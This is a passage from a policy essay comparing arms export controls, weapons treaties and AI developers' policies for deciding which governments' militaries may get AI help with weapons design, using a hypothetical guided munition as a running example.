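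The most specific accusation concerns Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee (2026) reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees inferred from this, with "moderate confidence", that some channel linked Zhipu to the unit, but they did not say what anyone discussed. Their report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes China's policies for drawing civilian AI into its armed forces, so a connection would not be surprising.

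Even if all the accusations are true, they show only that Chinese developers help their own military. OpenAI and Google openly help the American military, and a Chinese list of American military companies would have to include both. An American critic of Zhipu therefore has to explain what is wrong with the PLA in particular, not just object to developers working for their country's military.

### Mistral and the case for independence

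The French developer Mistral gives a reason for military work that doesn't depend on having a rival. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* describes a three-year agreement with the Ministry of the Armed Forces, from December 2025, covering operations, intelligence and research. The bodies entitled to use Mistral's models include the national aerospace research office and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The commission designs France's nuclear warheads but also does much civilian research, and the ministry didn't specify in its announcement which work the models will support.

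In a statement quoted by Marchandon, Mistral said its models would run on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies". Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and embedded systems and justifies the collaboration by "France's technological independence". It does not appeal to NATO or democracy, although France is a democracy and a NATO member.

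Mistral didn't say which country France should be independent of, but the United States is the obvious candidate because most of the alternatives to Mistral are American. The case for independence grew stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after the Commerce Department's order. A French military project that relied on those models would have lost access, however good France's relations with Washington were.

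Any country can appeal to independence. Chinese officials speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", and Reuters reports that the PLA's preference for DeepSeek reflects a wish to depend less on Western technology. If Mistral relied on independence alone, it could not object to a Chinese developer that gave the PLA a domestic model. But independence is a more modest aim than superiority and should alarm other countries less, because it requires only that France control its own tools.

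For the same reason, the argument justifies less. It explains why the French army should use a French model, but not why France needs a new munition in 8 months instead of 24. It also doesn't settle what Mistral should do if the Gulf ministry asks for help developing a munition, since the ministry might also want a model that Washington can't switch off.

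## What arms export controls show about treating allies and adversaries differently

Governments had to decide who could have their weapons technology long before AI developers did. They can sort countries into groups and lists, judge each recipient's behavior, or join a ban that covers everyone, and most do some of each. The first two are forms of end-user and end-use control, which permits or refuses a transfer based on who will hold the item and what they will use it for.

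The three models lead to different results for the guided munition. They can be compared using hypothetical requests from Britain, Saudi Arabia (the Gulf state) and China.

### Clubs and country lists

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to Moscow applied to its own government, which generally had to ask the committee for an exception that any member could block.

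In 1985, CoCom's members eased their export rules for China because it had become a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union. The next year, the United States agreed to fit about 50 Chinese fighter jets with American avionics, but it suspended that work in 1989 after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Without a common rival, it could admit more countries than CoCom, but its members agree on less. They set control lists together and tell one another about some of their sales, but each decides for itself whom to supply. Changing the lists requires consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and several Western governments have added their own controls.

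Decisions about exporting American technology depend mostly on American law. The State Department licenses weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls civilian goods with military uses, such as AI chips, and sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the chip controls also apply to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in these countries, much as Anthropic's ownership rule does. Commerce can also control unlisted items based on their end use or end user.

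Under the ITAR text on FindLaw, current to January 2025, the State Department has a "policy of denial" for weapons exports to China and seven other countries, and a similar policy with exceptions for a longer list. An American company may not propose a sale to any of these countries without approval. Not all of them are rivals, since a country can be listed because of UN sanctions or an old embargo. Cyprus, a member of the European Union, is listed with exceptions.

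Britain gets the most favorable treatment. In 2024 the State Department created an exemption for AUKUS, a security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. The exemption lets approved organizations in the three countries exchange many weapons, designs and services without a license. More than 700 British and Australian organizations had joined by the end of 2025, according to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

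Even so, the exemption leaves out much of what a munition program needs. Its Excluded Technology List, printed in the Federal Register (2024), includes know-how for manufacturing missiles, rockets and bombs, as well as items restricted by the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries that tries to limit the spread of missiles. The Department of State found that about 18 percent of license requests for Britain and Australia over three months involved excluded technology. It processed them in 16.6 days on average.

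The exemption also doesn't let Britain pass American technology on. A British company that uses American data to make a munition needs American approval to sell it to Saudi Arabia. An AI developer could write a similar condition into a contract, requiring an ally that got help with a design to get the developer's consent before sharing it.

### The AI diffusion rule and what replaced it

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to apply a worldwide country list to AI through its AI diffusion rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes the rule's three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. A buyer in the middle tier could import the equivalent of up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a license but faced limits on larger purchases. The rule barred sales to the bottom tier.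 It also controlled the weights of some closed models.

The tiers did not match American alliances. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia. Ireland and Taiwan, which have no defense treaty with the United States, were in the top tier.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration would replace the rule, which Nvidia and other companies had opposed. Partner governments had complained too. The Commerce Department later called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but did not formally remove most of it, including the control on model weights, until November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main controls in the new rule:

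- A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold works out to about 760 H100 chips.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license because of the risk of diversion, meaning that the chips might end up with someone else. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

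The United States restricted chip exports to Brazil and Thailand even though both are formally designated major non-NATO allies. It was concerned about what might happen to the chips after they arrived, rather than whether the two governments were friendly.

The US has loosened its export controls on China in one respect. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department now reviews applications to export some AI chips case by case, after presuming since 2022 that they should be denied. The government receives 25 percent of the revenue from sales to approved Chinese customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. This gives it a financial reason to approve more sales.

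Washington has also used export controls without distinguishing among countries. Under the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, British users needed a license just as Chinese users did. Mayer Brown notes that one legal ground for the order concerned military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, and that nobody had previously used it to restrict all foreigners. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

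### Judging the recipient's conduct

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to assess each export, even to an ally. Article 6 forbids a transfer that would violate a UN arms embargo or the exporter's other treaty obligations. It also forbids a transfer if the exporting government knows the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, such as attacks on civilians.

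If Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty doesn't rule out an export, Article 7 requires the government to assess the risks objectively and without discrimination. Officials ask whether the weapons would undermine peace, and whether someone could use them for terrorism, organized crime, or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. They also consider precautions that could reduce these risks. They must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains, but the treaty doesn't define "overriding".

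Britain and China have joined the Arms Trade Treaty. Saudi Arabia hasn't, but members' sales to it are still covered because the duties fall on the exporter. The United States signed in 2013, never ratified and renounced its signature in 2019. The treaty covers finished weapons, ammunition and parts, but not advice or designs on their own, so an AI developer could help design a munition without triggering the treaty.

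The European Union's rules go further because they cover military technology, including designs that a company sends electronically. EU governments judge each application by eight criteria:

1. the exporter's international obligations, including embargoes;
2. the recipient's respect for human rights and the laws of war;
3. tension or armed conflict inside the recipient country;
4. peace and stability in the region;
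5. the security of EU members and of friendly and allied countries;
6. the buyer's attitude to terrorism, its alliances and its respect for international law;
7. the risk of diversion or unwanted re-export;
8. whether the purchase suits the recipient's economy and technical capacity.

A government must refuse an export that fails any of the first four criteria and must take the others into account. Under the second, for example, it must refuse if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the equipment for internal repression. Alliances count under the fifth and sixth criteria, but under the rules an ally's security interests can't affect the judgment on human rights or regional peace. A developer that adopted this order could favor an ally only after the ally had met the criteria on conduct.

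An EU government that refuses an arms export license tells the other member governments. If one of them wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years, it must first consult the government that refused, and explain its decision if it goes ahead. AI developers could share refusals of weapons requests in a similar way, so that a ministry couldn't try one company after another without anyone noticing.

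### Bans that cover everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treat allies and adversaries alike. Their members may not develop these weapons, transfer them to anyone or help another state make them. The chemical convention forbids helping "anyone" and requires governments to apply its prohibitions to people and companies through criminal law, so no license is available for helping even the closest ally with a nerve-agent warhead.

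Officials still have to decide which exports of ingredients and equipment to allow, because factories can use many of the same chemicals to make pesticides and weapons. Supplier countries coordinate these decisions through the Australia Group, founded in 1985. A weapons ban that treats allies and adversaries alike can thus coexist with rules about whom to trust with the materials.

Governments also sometimes break bans they have joined. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons program after joining the 1972 convention, which has no inspectors. The chemical weapons convention has inspectors, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining it in 2013. Even so, a ban gives a developer the same reason to refuse every government, which an export list can't do.

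### The nuclear treaty and the waiver for India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 applies the same rules to allies and adversaries but leaves nuclear-weapon states some room to favor their allies. It recognizes five such states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. None of the five may give a nuclear weapon to anyone or help a country outside the five to make one. But the treaty doesn't forbid them to help one another with designs, and the United States has cooperated with Britain on nuclear weapons since 1958.

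The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other members does not follow alliances. The treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state but bars Germany and Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return for accepting this distinction, the members without nuclear weapons were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

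India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later required most customers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. In 2008, after the United States had long campaigned for it, the group waived that condition for India. India had promised to put its civilian reactors under inspection, keep its military ones separate and continue its moratorium on tests.

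The suppliers wrote the waiver for India by name, when they could have set conditions that any country might meet. Its defenders could point to India's conduct, since India had a good record of not spreading nuclear technology. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. China later supplied Pakistan with more reactors, saying an older agreement covered them. China might have done so anyway, but the waiver made it harder for the United States to object on principle.

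### One munition under each system

The table assumes that an American developer faces the US lists and the bans, and that a French one faces the EU criteria.

| Rule | British recipient | Saudi recipient | Chinese recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arms export lists | No license for some design work; a fast license for excluded technology | License, case by case | Policy of denial |
| EU criteria | Assessed, and probably approved | Depends on the risk of unlawful strikes and repression | Refused under the EU's 1989 arms embargo |
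| Chemical and biological bans, ordinary warhead | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chemical ban, nerve-agent warhead | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nuclear treaty, help designing a warhead | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden by the treaty, but US law forbids it |

Whether an American company needs a license to help a British firm design a munition depends on the munition. A short-range guided bomb might fall outside the missile regime, in which case a license exemption would let the company help an approved British firm design the bomb, but not share the know-how to manufacture it. Under the EU criteria, officials should also consider where Britain might sell the munition, because it could reach Saudi Arabia through Britain.

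American arms exports to Saudi Arabia begin with an application to the State Department, which can refuse whenever it thinks refusal would serve national security, foreign policy or "world peace". For the most sensitive weapons, the buyer signs a promise not to pass them on, and Congress gets notice of large sales. Under the EU process, governments assess Saudi conduct more directly, and they could reasonably approve or refuse a sale. The Saudi air force killed many civilians in Yemen after 2015, but a truce in 2022 largely stopped its strikes there.

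Even without the embargo, the EU's fourth criterion would also be an obstacle to arms exports to China. It requires member states to refuse an export when there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the weapon to press a territorial claim by force, and China threatens to take Taiwan by force.

### Friends who changed sides and weapons that moved on

The United States sold F-14 fighters to the shah of Iran when his country was a US ally bordering the Soviet Union. The revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 inherited 79 of the planes and used them against Iraq. Washington cut off spare parts, and over time Iran struggled to keep the planes flying. Iran had more success with a simpler American weapon, the TOW guided anti-tank missile, which it learned to copy and now makes as the Toophan.

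By withholding parts, the United States kept some control over planes it had already delivered. An AI developer would have no similar control over a finished design. Iran took the TOW missile apart to copy it, but a government that inherited a weapon's drawings wouldn't need to do that.

Governments also break their own rules about rivals. In 1985 and 1986, despite an American embargo, the Reagan administration secretly arranged for Iran to get about 2,000 more TOW missiles, partly to free hostages in Lebanon.

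Weapons sold to an ally can reach an enemy even if the ally's government doesn't change. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, an organization that traces weapons in war zones, described an anti-tank guided weapon made in the European Union. The manufacturer sold it to the United States, which supplied it to a party in the Syrian war. Islamic State forces had it in Iraq within two months of its leaving the factory. Almost any rule that allows sales to allies would have permitted the original sale, since the buyer was the United States.

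Companies have deceived licensing officials too. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and described them in its export papers as simpler models. Japan was a member of CoCom, but the committee couldn't veto a sale it didn't know about.

### Arms for the war in Yemen

Saudi Arabia and its partners began bombing Yemen in March 2015, often with American and British guided bombs. In October 2016 the coalition bombed a funeral in the capital, Sanaa, and killed about 140 people. Britain, then in the European Union, kept approving arms sales to Saudi Arabia under export criteria meant to prevent such attacks.

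In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that Britain's decisions were unlawful. Ministers had not tried to determine whether earlier strikes had broken the laws of war, so they could not properly judge the risk of future violations. The government stopped issuing new licenses, repeated its assessment and decided that any violations were "isolated incidents". It resumed approvals in July 2020.

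Other governments reached different conclusions from the same eight criteria. Germany halted most arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, while France continued to sell. Saudi Arabia was one of the most valuable customers for British and French arms makers, and the criteria left governments enough room for judgment that this could influence their decisions.

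American decisions also varied by administration. The Obama administration withheld a sale of guided munitions in 2016, and the Trump administration approved it the next year. In May 2019 Trump's officials declared an emergency to avoid congressional review of about $8 billion in arms for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress voted to block many of the sales, but Trump vetoed its resolutions. Joe Biden stopped sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia in 2021 and allowed them again in 2024.

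Conduct criteria don't stop a government determined to sell arms, but they gave campaigners in Britain a standard to cite in court, and the case interrupted new approvals for about a year. If Britain's only rule had been to supply friendly countries, the court would have had nothing to enforce. OpenAI's factors for choosing governments resemble the EU criteria, but outsiders can't sue to make the company apply them.

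### What licensing officials have that developers lack

The State Department has specialist staff and can consult the Pentagon and intelligence agencies about a buyer. eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* describes the department's Blue Lantern program, which monitors how recipients use American arms and technology. An unfavorable check can lead the department to refuse later licenses. Officials make only a few hundred checks a year. Embassy staff can check whether a missile is still in its warehouse, but neither they nor an AI developer can count the copies of a digital design.

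Governments can also punish people who lie, while a developer can only close an account or sue for breach of contract. A willful violation of the American arms export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Judicial review gives arms export controls only a limited advantage over AI developers' policies. British courts could examine the Yemen licenses, but according to the eCFR, American arms licensing decisions are "highly discretionary" and excluded from review under the main law on administrative procedure. A company refused a license has 30 days to ask the State Department to reconsider. The Department must still reveal more than developers do, because it normally can't keep secret the countries and types of weapon its licenses cover.

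Developers have one advantage over licensing officials, who see a description of the planned work before it starts. A developer that monitors its service can see the actual requests as they arrive. If a ministry with permission to develop an interceptor began asking about ground targets, the developer could stop helping that day. This works only if the contract lets the developer see the requests, and Anthropic could not see them on the Pentagon's systems.

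### Whether AI help with weapons already needs a license

American law already controls technical data and defense services, both of which a model might provide. eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term to include information "required for the design, development, production" or testing of a weapon. The definition excludes public information and the general engineering principles that universities teach. eCFR's *Defense service* includes helping foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, to design, develop or engineer a weapon.

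If an American developer signed a contract to help the Saudi ministry design the munition, it would almost certainly be providing a defense service and would need the State Department's approval. Using only Saudi data wouldn't remove that requirement. The department says it regulates such services partly to control the use of American expertise, "even if no technical data is transferred".

The law is much less clear when a stranger asks a public chatbot. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can be technical data, because the definition depends on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it. The developer would then probably be the exporter, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. An answer drawn from public sources isn't necessarily exempt, because a model can combine scattered facts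 into a design that nobody has published.

Some evidence suggests that models can produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert on the arms regulations. Every model answered straightforward questions with information that would probably count as technical data in at least one weapon category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, and they withheld the categories for security reasons, so the results don't show how much time a weapons laboratory would save.

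The more of the engineering a model does, the more it resembles a consultant, and the less convincingly its developer can say it only supplies a tool. A company that sells ordinary drafting software doesn't usually become a weapons consultant when a foreign customer draws a missile with it. For years the Commerce Department took a similar view of cloud software, and Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access alone is not an export. But drafting software doesn't choose the shape of a fin or explain why a guidance system failed, as a model can.

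Just Security found no authoritative guidance from the agencies on model outputs. It also says developers can't reliably apply the rules themselves. Whether an output is allowed often depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can fake, and an expert can take hours to decide whether a single document is controlled. Blocking every topic that might be controlled would make models much less useful to civilian engineers. The article suggests that regulators concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and consider whether foreign models already offer the same help.

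The US Army laboratory needs no export license for its own use of an AI model, because it is not a foreign person. The EU criteria and the Arms Trade Treaty also don't apply when a developer helps its own country's army at home. Of the three models of arms control, only the universal bans restrict what a government may develop for itself. American export law gives a developer a legal reason to refuse the Chinese institute and a process for considering the Saudi ministry, but nobody in that system considers whether the Army should have the munition sixteen months sooner.

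## Rules that do not depend on nationality

If developers judged every country by the same rule, somebody would have to ask whether the US Army should get its guided munition sixteen months sooner. Some critics think developers once had a neutral idea of danger and gave it up when armies became their customers. Most of them make only part of the case, but the whole argument would run like this:

1. Developers present their safety tests as measurements of what a model can do.
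2. What a model can do does not change with the customer.
3. Developers leave military uplift out of the tests because their military customers are friendly.
4. The tests therefore no longer measure danger.

### Whether friendship explains the gap

The developers' wording supports the first premise. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for instance, tracks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift to an actor" who wants a CBRN weapon, whoever that actor is. Its list of tracked capabilities does not include conventional weapons.

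The second premise is true of a model's abilities but not of uplift, since an arms laboratory with wind tunnels and experienced engineers may gain less from the same answer than a laboratory without them. The critics can easily correct the premise, because uplift depends on a customer's skill and equipment, not its loyalties.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the companies left conventional weapons out of their policies to suit military customers. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, nine months before it announced exceptions for government agencies. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, while it still banned military work. Neither document had a threshold for conventional weapons, but given those dates, the companies can't have left them out to suit military customers they already had. More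 likely, they were worried about disasters on the scale of a pandemic. The timing of Anthropic's later change looks more suspicious, since it dropped its threshold for state weapons programs in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. But no public evidence connects the two, and the change did nothing to settle the dispute.

So the conclusion is too strong. The tests still measure some dangers, such as help with pathogens. But a developer that reports a model below every threshold and then supplies it to an arms laboratory has not measured the danger that matters most with that customer, whatever its reason for leaving out the test.

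### Khlaaf and Myers West on the arms race

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Khlaaf also co-wrote *Mind the Gap*.

A society's risk tolerance is how much harm it will put up with, while a risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act. The distinction comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and that public institutions should decide how much to accept. AI companies do both jobs when they write their own thresholds and then test their own models against them.

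Starr is a well-chosen example because he was not naive about rivals. He worked on the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. Yet during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, he proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a country can compete with a rival without giving up its safety standards. But Starr's limit applied to power stations, which are not meant to hurt anyone, and nobody applied it to warheads. The precedent supports strict rules against accidents but offers little guidance on how fast a country should develop weapons.

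Khlaaf and Myers West would also reject the first premise of the neutrality argument, or at least the idea that a test of general ability could measure danger. They say safety depends on the use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model is fit for weapons development. They want the same engineering standard and laws of war to apply whoever the enemy is.

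Most of their examples concern models that fail. They write that Israeli forces used models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza despite evidence that such models handled Arabic poorly. The worry with the guided munition is the opposite, that the help will work. Better testing would make the munition more reliable without making its owner less likely to start a war.

Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, judges and civil society to decide how much risk is acceptable. An American body of this kind might well let the American army move at any speed, since the people most at risk from its munitions live elsewhere. Khlaaf and Myers West partly recognize this problem, because they want such bodies to consider "to whom safety is afforded", and a neutral answer would have to take foreigners into account.

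### What defenders of the distinction can say

Defenders can reply that risk depends on intentions and safeguards as well as capability. Suppose the munition would kill 1,000 people if its owner used it in an unjust war, and the chance of this is 2 percent for one state and 20 percent for another. The expected number of deaths is 20 for the first state and 200 for the second, so a developer could sensibly help the first and refuse the second. This is a good argument against treating every customer identically. But both estimates start from the same 1,000 deaths. A developer that hasn't measured what its model contributes is missing that part of the calculation, so it can't tell whether even the lower risk is acceptable.

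Trust is a reason to give someone access to a dangerous tool, but the tool still belongs on the list of dangerous things. People trust the police and the army with tools they would not give to a stranger, yet police forces lock their guns away, keep records of who has them and investigate shootings.

A better reply is that conventional arms have lawful uses and biological weapons have none. A developer can block help with biological weapons for everybody without denying anything to a legitimate customer. If it blocked help with missiles in the same way, it would turn away Ukraine along with Russia. This explains why a developer might handle the two kinds of weapon differently, but not why it would measure a model's ability to help with only one of them. Microsoft and Google both track nuclear weapons capabilities as dangerous, even though American law allows the federal government to design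 such weapons.

The real reason may be scale, since one pathogen could kill millions of people, far more than one conventional munition could. But conventional weapons have killed far more people than chemical, biological and nuclear weapons combined, and a model that speeds up munitions research in general would affect more than one munition.

Together, these replies make a strong case for letting access vary, but none of them justifies leaving out the measurement. The table shows how four more neutral rules would treat the requests for help with the munition.

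| Rule | US Army laboratory | Gulf ministry | Chinese institute | Armed group | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and publish uplift, decide access separately | Probably help, as now | Case by case, as now | Refusal, as now | Refusal, as now | The developer, or a government testing institute |
| Ban weapons work for every customer | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | The developer, or governments under a treaty |
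| Apply human rights and humanitarian law | Depends on its conduct and safeguards | Depends on its conduct and safeguards | Probably refusal | Refusal | The developer |
| Require membership of a verified safety regime | Eligible if the United States joins | Eligible if its state joins | Eligible if China joins | Not eligible | International inspectors |

### Measuring military uplift and publishing it

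No developer or institute appears to have published a measurement of how much a model speeds up conventional weapons design. Armies or their contractors may have classified figures. Public research on military AI mostly tests other things, such as military decision-making (*WARBENCH*, 2026) and operational planning (*MA-Bench*, 2026).

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) reports a test of 21 models on 519 prompts drawn from American military doctrine, including the law of war. The models varied widely in how well they followed the doctrine. The test covers a model's accuracy and refusals, not whether it saves engineers time. It is also only partly neutral between countries, because the law of war binds every army but a benchmark built on Chinese doctrine could rank the same models differently.

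Research on CBRN weapons offers a better pattern for a munitions test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recommends fixing the threshold before the test, so that nobody can move it after seeing the results. It also distinguishes between help in creating a new plan and help in improving an existing one. A model might be good at only one of these, which would matter for the munition because the Army laboratory and the Chinese institute have old designs to improve, while the armed group would be starting with nothing.

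The same study gives a reason not to judge uplift by how impressive the answers look. By one of its measures, models gave expert-level instructions for every type of CBRN weapon but provided material uplift only for radiological ones. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a model may answer detailed questions about the ingredients of a chemical weapon and still be unable to work out how to make one, so regulators should test models' abilities instead of their knowledge. For a munition, this means timing engineers on a realistic design problem with and without the model.

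The developer could announce that its model cuts a typical project from 24 months to 8 and still help the Army and refuse the institute, as before. But it would have to defend that choice openly, and Congress would know that it might have only one budget cycle to review a weapon. Shoker wants companies to be far more candid with the public and their own staff about the military uses they allow. A measured uplift would give both groups a specific figure to debate.

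A developer could adopt this rule on its own, but it could also quietly abandon the rule unless a law required the test. A government institute would be harder to ignore and could use classified data, but it might keep the results secret, and it would be assessing help to its own country's army.

The main weakness of publishing how much a model speeds up weapons research is that the figure also advertises the model. If an American company announced that its model tripled the speed of this research, many armies would want the model, and China would have a new reason to hurry. The developer could limit the damage by publishing a rough range and withholding the details of the tasks. Rivals will probably estimate the speedup anyway, and their estimates may be too high.

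### Banning a use for every customer

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on September 14, 2026. According to *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (KIRO 7, 2026), the code bans models from helping to build weapons. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a ban on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the munition example, a ban on all weapons would require Microsoft's models to refuse all four requesters, including the US Army, while a ban on CBRN weapons would not require them to refuse any.

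Microsoft would enforce the code itself by training its models to follow it, but had not begun doing so when it published the draft. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version for models developed from 2027.

Even a total ban would leave a large gap. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not the ones it hosts for other companies. If Microsoft's model refused a request, the customer could try another company's model on the same cloud.

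A company also might not apply a sweeping ban literally. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, a separate set of rules for customers of its AI services, already forbids using them "in any manner that can inflict harm". Almost no military work could comply with that rule as written, yet Microsoft has supplied AI services to Israel's Defense Ministry. A narrower ban that the company enforced would be more useful.

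Governments could impose a ban on everyone, but the talks on autonomous weapons show how hard that is. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia said existing law was enough.

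The members settled on two years of expert talks, in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether the result will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The Red Cross has the stronger argument on neutrality, because voluntary rules would let each army make its own exceptions. The United States and Russia are rivals, but both have advanced weapons programs, so both would give up more under a common ban than most of the countries asking for one.

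A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a bomb that flies to a target chosen by a pilot, because such a bomb is not autonomous. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a wider test, under which a weapon needs extra oversight if it depends on modern machine learning, with the risks that brings, and if the machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, even with a person supervising. Their examples come from the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and several other countries, and the test has no separate standard for allies.

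That test would cover a munition that uses a neural network to recognize tanks, but not one with a simple, predictable tracking system, even if an AI model had designed every part. Both approaches regulate AI inside a weapon, not the use of AI to accelerate weapons research.

Rivals can at least discuss common limits. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* came out of a two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts, including former officials and people with experience of weapons design. It is only a draft, and the participants could not commit their governments to anything.

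The more serious problem with banning all weapons work is that it treats an invader and its victim alike. If no developer would help anyone with munitions, Ukraine would lose that help along with Russia, and whichever side already had the larger arsenal would keep its advantage. That drawback does not matter for biological weapons, might be acceptable for autonomous weapons, and is probably too great for ordinary guided munitions.

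### Applying human rights and humanitarian law to every government

A developer could instead judge every government, including its own, by international law. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) recommends this in place of contracts that allow all lawful use. Allison-Hope and Levine, both consultants on technology and human rights, think international human rights and humanitarian law give companies a firmer standard than "democratic values" or "safety", which people can interpret to suit themselves.

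They find three faults in the contract term "all lawful use". National law may fall short of human rights standards, as they think American surveillance law does. A government may signal that it doesn't intend to obey its own laws. And a company that accepts the term from the US government will find it harder to refuse a more brutal government, because it will need a reason for treating the two differently. The last point should worry developers most, because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the United States.

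The practical method is human rights due diligence, in which a company investigates whom its products might harm, acts to prevent foreseeable harm, and checks whether its measures worked. Companies in every industry are expected to do this under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

For the munition, the developer would look at how each army chooses targets, whether it investigates civilian deaths and who can hold it to account. Governments are meant to ask similar questions under the Arms Trade Treaty, but a developer could also ask them about designs and about its own country's army. The US Army would not pass automatically. Allison-Hope and Levine argue that the Pentagon greatly increased the danger to civilians by dismantling the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was set up to reduce civilian casualties.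 A developer that agreed might help with the munition only if the Pentagon restored the center's work, or might help with an interceptor first.

The developer would be the main enforcer, since the Guiding Principles are not a treaty and no court applies them directly. Microsoft's *Achieving our mission* states that the company assesses how its technologies affect human rights. Yet Microsoft learned from a newspaper what an Israeli intelligence unit was doing with its cloud. Classified weapons work would be even harder to investigate. A company could ask a ministry for evidence and refuse the work if it got none, but that would favor governments that are good at producing paperwork.

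Humanitarian law governs how armies fight but not whether they should be fighting, so an aggressor that attacks only soldiers can obey it completely. Human rights law partly fills this gap, because the UN Human Rights Committee considers deaths caused by aggression to be violations of the right to life. A developer that used this standard would have to ask which wars the munition was for, as well as how carefully the army would aim it.

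### Admitting states that accept inspection

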